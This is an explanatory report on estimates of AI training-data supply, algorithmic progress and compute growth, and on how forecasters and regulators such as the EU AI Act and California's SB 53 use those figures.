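It is too early to judge the second forecast because its interval has only just begun. Grok 4, still the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, used about a hundredth of the compute at which the stock would run out. If all of that compute had gone into compute-optimal training on text, it would have required about 41 trillion tokens, or 91 trillion with fivefold overtraining, both well below 300 trillion. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, warns that real-world training data could run out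 within six years, according to the news summary *AI May Be Running Out Of Data, Stanford Report Warns*. The 2024 paper's interval also ends in 2032, so the warning may not be independent evidence.

The forecast also assumed that developers would keep making their text-training runs larger. After GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing according to Transformer, OpenAI turned towards post-training instead. If other developers do the same, they will need less text, and the stock of text will last longer than projected.

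### Other sources of data

Repeating data cannot extend the 300 trillion tokens much further because the estimate already includes repetition. A developer could instead keep the dataset fixed and add parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could match the gains from up to 100 times more compute-optimal training, after which performance would level off.

Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold something like a quadrillion tokens. Adding them to a high estimate of the text on the open web would delay running out of data by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues call training on this material a grave violation of users' privacy. Rival companies also control different parts of it, and much of it is probably of lower quality than web text.

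Images and video could add about as much data as the web's text. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens. With around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, this comes to some 400 trillion tokens. Counting every type of data and allowing for uncertainty, Epoch estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion effective tokens would be available by 2030. The upper figure generously assumes that there are 6 quadrillion tokens of text and images, that this stock doubles by 2030, that 20% of it passes the quality filter, and that developers use each token ten times. There is also little research on whether training on images makes a model better at language, so developers might gain a good image model and still lack text.

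Synthetic data, which AI models generate, has no such fixed limit. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But when a model is trained repeatedly on model output, its own output can become more uniform and less realistic than human writing. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

The results are better where a computer can check the answers. A developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, then test each one and train only on those that pass. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games without human examples because the rules determine who has won. It is less clear how well this works for essays or business plans, which no simple test can grade. Epoch AI was still fairly hopeful about such work, arguing that judging it is often easier than producing it and that language models can do some of the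 judging.

Synthetic data takes compute to generate. Epoch AI considered a developer who uses one model to write the training data for another with ten times its training compute. Letting the older model reason step by step makes its output good enough for this, but each useful token then takes about ten times as much compute to generate. If both models are compute-optimal, the older one has about a third as many parameters. Writing a token also takes only a third as many operations per parameter as training on one, so generating the whole dataset takes about as much compute as training on it. This roughly doubles the total compute, which a large developer might accept if it had no more text.

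The growth of reinforcement learning since late 2024 has strengthened the case for synthetic data in fields where answers can be checked, because people must supply problems and ways to grade the attempts, but not worked answers. In a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI estimated that general-purpose training datasets had recently grown 2.7x a year. It argued that developers could keep increasing compute even if human-provided data grew much more slowly, because reasoning training uses compute to create data. It concluded that human text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole would not. The evidence for this is good in mathematics and programming and much thinner elsewhere.

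### What a token count leaves out

A common objection is that tokens are not interchangeable. A token from a physics textbook and one from a product listing count equally towards the 300 trillion if both pass the filter, but a model learns different things from them. The researchers' revision supports the objection, because most of the change between 2022 and 2024 came from new beliefs about which text is good enough and how often developers can reuse it, not from a new count of the web. Small models trained on carefully chosen synthetic text have also matched larger ones trained on ordinary web pages, so a developer with better data may need far less of it.

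The shortage can also be worse for the most useful data. A developer may have trillions of tokens of general prose but almost nothing that shows how an accountant closes a company's books. Copyright disputes are most likely to restrict access to books and established news outlets, whose text is especially valuable. Villalobos and colleagues accept that the right data depends on the skills a developer wants to train, but their model doesn't account for this.

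In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called their assumptions of unchanged trends and no major gains in data efficiency "unrealistic". They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%, based on a poll of some of Epoch's staff. In 2024 they again expected developers to overcome the shortage, since scarcity would attract money and research. They could not say how much of the past improvement in algorithms came from learning more from the same data, although this could considerably change the projected date when data runs out.

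Paying people to write more general text would not solve the problem. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They thought buying small amounts of particular kinds of data might be worthwhile. Reinforcement learning makes such purchases more attractive because a model can attempt the same well-designed task many times, which gives the developer much more training than the task's text alone would.

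To keep improving their models as web text runs short, developers must get more of the useful training signal from other sources. Epoch AI expected specialist data for high-value problems to become increasingly valuable, and Mechanize is one of the companies that supply such data by selling training tasks. Besiroglu, who had compared the use of human writing to a "literal gold rush" in Fortune (2024), set out with his co-founders to build virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data for AI developers.

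## Measuring algorithmic progress

Outsiders can count the operations in a training run and estimate how much text exists, but no one can count improvements in methods, so researchers infer algorithmic progress from the performance gains that compute does not explain. If a new model outperforms an older one that had the same training compute, they attribute the difference to its methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that economists measure technological progress in a similar way, by taking the growth in output and subtracting the part that extra labour and capital can explain. In both fields, the remainder also includes the effects of any other causes that researchers did not measure.

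*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the standard estimate for language models. The researchers found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Later estimates run from about 1.6x to 60x a year, partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

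The method began with image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best system of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving about every 15 months. They warned that such a comparison covers only tasks the older system could already do. For a task that has only just become possible, the old method might need so much compute that the ratio would mean little. In a 2022 study of the same image test, Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model instead of direct comparison and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

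### A scaling law with time in it

Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law that relates a model's error to its parameters N and its training tokens D. They then let both inputs become more effective every year:

L = E + A / (N × e^(n×t))^a + B / (D × e^(d×t))^b

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and n and d are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. If n is zero, a model of a given size has as many effective parameters in 2023 as in 2012. If n is 0.69, that number doubles every year, because e^0.69 is about 2.

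The regression can only estimate n and d indirectly. It estimates how fast the error falls over time among models of equal size and data, then divides that rate by the exponent a or b, which describes how much the error falls as the model or dataset grows. The division converts the fall in error into the extra parameters or data that would have had the same effect. If the exponents are wrong, the estimated rate of progress will therefore be wrong too.

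Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d when physical compute stays fixed. In terms of doubling times,

1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

For example, if parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

To fit the formula, the researchers collected data on more than 400 language models from around 200 papers and tested 25 of the models themselves. About 231 models, published from 2012 to 2023, had enough data to use. Each had a score on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text long used to test how well models predict the next token. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that no single paper counted too heavily.

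They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and checking its prediction for the missing one. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores. Another version did very slightly better, but it needed two more constants and gave a separate rate of progress for each test. They usually dropped E, the error that no model can remove, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and reported that this barely changed the doubling times.

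The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a yearly gain of 2.7x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gave 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Researcher Parker Whitfill later found an error in the code. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, fixing it changed little, but recalculating with updated data widened the 95% interval to between 1.5x and 64x a year, while the central estimate stayed at about 3x.

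### Effective compute and how to divide the credit

With the rounded halving time of eight months, efficiency grows by 2^(12/8), or 2.83x, a year. If training compute grows 4.5x, the middle of the range that Epoch AI recommended in 2024, effective compute grows

4.5 × 2.83 ≈ 12.7x a year

At that rate it doubles every 3.3 months. The original interval for algorithmic progress alone allows anything from about 8x to 29x.

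Ho and colleagues applied their estimated rate of algorithmic progress to 2014–2023 and found that better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth. They were wary of the 22,000 figure because no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Also, some methods that help large models do little for small ones, so a developer today could not necessarily match a 2014 model with 1/22,000 of its compute.

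They also estimated how much of the fall in prediction error came from better algorithms and how much from larger models and datasets. This is harder, because the benefit of a better algorithm depends on the size of the model that uses it, so the answer changes with the order in which the improvements are added. They therefore used Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members, which averages over every possible order. On this measure, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

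The share varies with the models compared. Efficiency accounts for about 41% of the gain between a recurrent network of 2012 and a better one of 2016, 19% between the same 2012 network and GPT-3, and only 5% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-2, released a year later. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was equivalent to about 7.2 times more compute (interval 3.3x to 45.7x), or almost two years of progress. The researchers found no strong evidence that algorithmic progress had sped up or slowed down. They thought its share had shrunk because developers were buying compute so much faster.

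### Repairing the Chinchilla law

The formula at the centre of this work comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models to find the compute-optimal division between parameters and text. They then used the answer to train a 70-billion-parameter model named Chinchilla. At the best division, making the model 1% larger reduces the error exactly as much as adding 1% more text, which requires

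a × A / N^a = b × B / D^b

Combined with C ≈ 6ND, this means the best model size grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, the exponent is one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

DeepMind's researchers estimated the best division of compute between model size and training data in three ways. Two pointed to roughly 20 tokens per parameter. In the third, they fitted a formula to their results, and the constants they published implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the difference in *Chinchilla Scaling*, which the three future founders of Mechanize wrote with Josh You.

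They worked from a published chart in which each dot represented one training run. A dot's position gave the run's compute and model size, and its colour gave the final error. They saved the page in SVG, a file format that stores each dot as a shape with exact coordinates and a colour code, and wrote a program to read the shapes. They used the axis labels to convert coordinates into FLOP and parameters, and the colour bar to convert colours into errors. The bar had only 256 shades, which limited precision to about 0.01. The size axis had no tick marks, so they had to assume that each label was level with its value. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five in which large models were trained on very little text.

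The published constants fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. First, DeepMind's researchers had rounded them too much. They gave the exponent b as 0.28, while comments in the paper's source files had 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that difference alone inflates the data term by 13%. Second, the software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early. The researchers had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to meet the software's stopping condition. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared.

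The early stop also explains why DeepMind's confidence intervals were so narrow. The interval for the exponent on compute ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500. The table compares the two fits.

| Quantity | DeepMind's fit | New fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
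| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

With Chinchilla's compute, a ratio of 70 tokens per parameter would have meant training a model of about 37 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. A ratio of 20 gives 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which is what DeepMind used. The correction brought the third method into line with the other two and with DeepMind's practice. The correction also matters for forecasts of data shortages, because a ratio of 70 would almost double the text needed for a given amount of compute. Given its standard errors, the new fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

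Later researchers have mostly upheld the advice but doubted the formula's precision. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) accepts the correction and finds that the advice holds under various changes to the original analysis. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that researchers often don't report those choices. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly predicts held-out runs better, and in one test it cut the error for larger models to about a third.

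Ho and colleagues fitted their own constants, so DeepMind's faulty ones did not carry over into their estimate of algorithmic progress. But they used the same form of equation, which was designed for transformers, even though more than half the models in their sample were not transformers.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Prediction error on old Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of ability. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, come closer to measuring what people want from a model. But the best models soon answer nearly every question correctly, and few benchmarks cover both old and new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers were co-authors.

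They gave every model m a capability C_m, and every benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4, GPT-4 would score 17% and GPT-5 93%. Two models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

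The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

To separate methods from compute, the researchers assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

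C_m = k × ln F + b

They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in different sizes with the same methods and data, so that nothing but compute varied. Sufficient data existed for only three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency is

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6x

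The estimate depends heavily on k. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4x a year, LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no good reason to drop it. When they followed the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

The index's weaknesses affect any rate calculated from it. It reduces ability to one number, although Claude models do better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. The choice of benchmarks sets the weights, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would count it twice. The newest, hardest tests have so few good scores that their difficulty is probably overestimated.

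The researchers also used the scale to look for changes in the rate of progress. Among the best models, the rate nearly doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a few months before reasoning models appeared. The evidence for a real acceleration is moderate. In simulated data with no acceleration, the same procedure wrongly detected one 38% of the time.

### The much higher catch-up estimate

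The largest recent estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that works on the danger of AI systems more capable than people. The team asked how quickly the compute requirement falls for matching an existing level of ability, regardless of who matches it.

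The calculation used Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each level of ability, the author listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through them. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement gave a yearly drop of 1.76 orders of magnitude, or about 60x. MIRI forecast a 20x drop for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

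Part of the gap between 60x and 3x comes from what each study counts. Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training up to 2023, while MIRI included post-training and reasoning models. MIRI also followed the cheapest models, whose cost will fall faster than the average model's. Many developers produce cheap models by distillation, training a small model on the output of a large one. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of its training compute. If a researcher counts only the small model's compute, this looks like a thirtyfold improvement in methods.

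Distillation needs a stronger model to copy. It lets a second company catch up cheaply, but the leading company can't learn from it how to build a model better than any that exists. So multiplying MIRI's 60x by the growth of training compute would not give the growth of effective compute at the frontier.

Lines through so few models can also give badly wrong estimates. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies a yearly gain of about 240 million times (5¹²). In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, and that test questions leak into training data. The author accepted these as important limitations.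 Another objection was that a few inefficient models such as Grok drove the result. The author replied that ability levels without those models still showed drops of 16x to 26x.

### Gains that appear only at scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by experiment. Neil Thompson of MIT, a co-author of the 2024 estimate, supervised the work, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for it.

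They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over a pre-transformer network gave 21.7x, but the complete modern design saved only 7.9x. Even with generous estimates from other studies of the gains from better data and other improvements they had not tested, the total for small models stayed below 100x, far short of 22,000x.

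The researchers then compared designs over a range of compute. Their older design was the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token after another and was standard before the transformer. At a fairly high error, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times less. Extending the two curves to the typical notable model of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a saving of several hundred times. Their account of the total is

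352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's division of compute) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two items account for 88% on a logarithmic scale. Both save more compute as training runs grow, so much of the apparently steady flow of inventions may have been a few inventions whose savings grew as developers bought more chips.

The total comes to 2.1x a year over 2012–2023. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with the earlier figure of 22,000x, which is 6.5 times as large. The true gap is larger, because the 22,000x covers only the nine years from 2014. At 2.83x a year, eleven years would give about 93,000x, or about 28 times what they can explain.

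Their argument also implies that a rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the researcher names the method used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains larger transformers each year with a mixture-of-experts design, which saves about half the compute at any size. The efficiency gain stays at about 2x relative to an ordinary transformer, but it grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, even though the developer has invented nothing new.

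The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but limited. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and the researchers extrapolated their curves across several orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and estimated a gain of more than 20,000x. Better tuning of the LSTM could also narrow the gap. Epoch AI adds that models improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, which scale dependence does not explain well.

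*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the idea as a formula. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In an extreme version of scale dependence, it equals min(A, T) × T. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing. Doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400. The paper also offers another reading of the experiments, in which developers found methods that work best at scale because they expected to keep scaling. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other methods and find them.

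In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team draws on past papers and small tests to report a related finding, that the largest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. This bears on whether automated research could keep speeding itself up without more chips.

### Separating methods from compute and data

Even if savings did not depend on scale, past records would make it hard to separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute. The best-funded developers tend to have the most chips and the best researchers, and both inputs have grown every year. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2024. Their formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date, which is untrue. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that proprietary techniques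 create differences of up to 61x in the compute needed for the same ability. It attributes a gain of 7.5x to improvements shared by the whole field, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000x.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that if developers with the most data also have the best methods, the regression attributes too much of the improvement to data and understates algorithmic progress. But the exponent for data in the 2024 fit was only about 0.04, far below what experiments with fixed methods show, which suggests an error in the other direction. Dividing by too small an exponent overstates the rate, by a factor of about nine in Whitfill's first estimate. The halving time would then be more than six years instead of 8.4 months.

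That correction is probably too large. Nine times 0.04 is 0.36, close to the exponent in the repaired Chinchilla law. But that law includes E, the irreducible error, while the 2024 fit mostly left it out. Omitting E shrinks the measured effects of both data and time, and dividing one effect by the other cancels much of the distortion. The objection still shows that the published interval is too narrow, because it covers only statistical noise.

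Better data also contributes to the measured gain. If a developer filters out bad web pages and the model learns faster, the 2024 formula counts this as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of the supposed progress in methods came from better data, though he thought true algorithmic advances had recently begun to contribute more.

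Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, compared the gains from better data with those from better training recipes. The experimenters took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0x compute saving and better recipes gave 3.7x. Combining the newest recipe with the newest data improved on the oldest pair by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, well short of the 44x obtained by multiplying the separate gains. The experimenters warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text, and that many recipe improvements are meant to keep very large training runs from failing.

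The experiment also shows how much the choice of test matters. The Pile, a collection released after OpenWebText, appeared to be worse than its predecessor. It contains computer code, patents and scientific papers, while the test consisted mainly of easy multiple-choice questions in English. A test of programming or legal knowledge could well have ranked The Pile higher.

### Choosing a rate

The estimates differ in period, scale and subject as well as in size:

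| Source | What it compares | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark ability of the best models | 6x | 1–50x |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16x or 60x | 2–200x for its forecast of 20x (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | Not given as a yearly rate |
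| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models, public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x (one standard deviation) |

Several researchers find it reassuring that different methods often give about 3x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools the estimates for language models and image recognition with figures based on the falling price of running models, and treats their agreement as support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such agreement is largely coincidence, because the cost of training a model and the cost of running it fall for different reasons. The second view is more persuasive, since distillation can lower the price of running a model even if nobody learns to train a frontier model more cheaply.

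In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives a best guess of about 10x a year for algorithmic progress, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He adds that the number might change from one day to the next. Training compute grows 5x a year, so his best guess implies that effective compute grows 50x a year, about four times the 12.7x implied by the older figures. His interval implies growth of 10x to 250x a year.

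He also points out why a gain of 10x a year is hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods would be about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. A more direct comparison is between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. That implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

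The largest gap in the evidence is about post-training. The tenfold saving from early reasoning models was a one-time gain, and developers publish too little about post-training for outsiders to calculate a trend. The main yearly figure, also 3x, is an informal estimate in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives no reasoning for it.

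## How safety strategists and regulators use the figures

Forecasters and lawmakers must choose a figure for the rate of algorithmic progress before researchers agree on one. They often use one of Epoch's, then add their own assumptions about what more compute will let AI do and how dangerous that will be. These assumptions usually affect the conclusion more than the figure does.

### From a growth rate to a date

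In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, worked out how much computing power the leading company would have. One input was Epoch's finding that chips become about 1.35 times as efficient each year. Dean's own study of suppliers suggested that chip production would grow 1.65x a year, limited mainly by memory and by the packaging that joins it to the processor. Multiplying the two gives growth in global AI compute of about 2.25x a year. Dean also expected the leading company's share of the world's chips to grow 1.5x a year:

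2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4x a year

Epoch's chip trend accounts for about a quarter of this growth on a logarithmic scale. Dean also compared estimates of how many chips each company owned with Epoch's wide ranges. Google and Amazon, for example, each had the equivalent of somewhere between 400,000 and 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2024.

The most dramatic part of the scenario depends instead on how much AI speeds up AI research. Dean lists a multiplier for this that rises from 4x in early 2027 to 2,000x by the end of the year. Nothing in Epoch's historical data approaches that acceleration. Dean describes the estimates of chip production and ownership as largely independent of the scenario, and later estimates as far more conditional on it. Even the near-term figures now look high. Dean projected a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP ending in May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ ending in February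 2026. The largest run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, although a developer could have kept a larger one secret.

Leopold Aschenbrenner used a simpler method in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He took Epoch's compute estimates for the GPT models and assumed that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. Effective compute would then grow about 10x a year, close to the 12.7x implied by Epoch's figures at the time. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size could produce an automated AI researcher by 2027. Epoch's data support the growth rate but not these comparisons.

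In April 2025, Sevilla wrote that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both relied heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagreed with their perspectives. A person can accept every growth rate in either work and still reject the conclusions based on them.

According to Epoch AI's 2025 impact report (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has since also used the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's measure of AI ability, to determine the recent rate of software progress, a parameter in the group's next forecasting model. This rate is much less certain than chip efficiency, since Ho and colleagues got a range of 1x to 50x a year using the method behind the index.

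A simplified forecast shows how far such uncertainty can move a date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives growth of about 5x a year for training compute and 2x to 6x for algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a strategist believes that AI will be able to carry out some dangerous task once developers train a model with 1,000 times today's effective compute. The number of years until then is

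t = ln(1,000) / (ln g + ln a)

where g is the yearly growth factor for compute and a the one for algorithmic efficiency. With g = 5 and a = 3, the answer is 6.91 / (1.61 + 1.10), or about 2.6 years.

The table starts from October 2026 and also shows the effect of slower compute growth. Its two lower rates come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later scenario that builds on the AI Futures Project's work. The forecast puts growth in global AI compute at about 2.2x a year today, falling to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because the machines that print advanced chips are in short supply. A developer's training compute would be limited to the same growth rates if its share of the world's chips stayed constant and its training runs got no longer.

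| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute grows 5x | Compute grows 2.2x | Compute grows 1.25x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.0 years (late 2029) | 4.7 years (mid-2031) | 7.5 years (spring 2034) |
| 3x | 2.6 years (spring 2029) | 3.7 years (mid-2030) | 5.2 years (end of 2031) |
| 6x | 2.0 years (late 2028) | 2.7 years (mid-2029) | 3.4 years (early 2030) |

Assuming that algorithmic progress is 6x a year rather than 2x moves the forecast date by one year if compute grows 5x a year, but by four years if compute growth falls to 1.25x. The rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers know least well, therefore matters most in forecasts where chips or money run short.

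The strategist also had to guess the factor of 1,000, because trends in inputs can't show how much effective compute is required. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, a requirement of 100 times today's effective compute gives a date in mid-2028, while 100,000 times gives one around the start of 2031.

### A fixed threshold and a growing number of models

The EU AI Act uses training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

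GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 such models, of which four came out in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. The count leaves out fine-tuned versions of the same model, so the number of separate products is higher.

The count is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision, and for eight models it gives no figure, only reasons to think they are above the threshold. Six others have estimates within 20% of the threshold. One of these is Inflection-2.5, whose developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute. That works out at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, but Epoch AI included the model because it outperformed a predecessor reported at 10²⁵. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold but might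 not be. Estimates like these can establish that the number is growing quickly, but a regulator would need the developer's own records to decide whether the law covers a particular model.

Forecasts suggest that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP will keep rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, three to nine times Epoch's count.

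American rules have mostly set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that level to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, used the same figure to define "controlled models", but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The threshold remains in state laws, including California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 counts the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Epoch's main total leaves out. The California law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

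Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many models would pass the American figure. The researchers first estimated the largest training run of each future year from spending, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. They then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one in roughly the same pattern as between 2010 and 2024, and drew random samples from that distribution. They ran three scenarios:

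| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The count rises quickly even though the number of notable models published each year grows by only 18% annually in the median scenario. Most of the increase comes from larger training runs, with 10²⁶ FLOP going from a frontier amount in 2025 to an average one by 2030. Raising the threshold would help regulators only briefly, because in the same projection models above 10²⁷ FLOP appear about a year after the first ones above 10²⁶, and there are more than 100 of them by 2030.

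A fixed threshold can also miss capable models that take less compute to train. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model of March 2023 with about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The law would cover dozens of models that are ordinary by current standards, but would not automatically cover a small new model as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the ordinary models, but also more of the small, capable ones.

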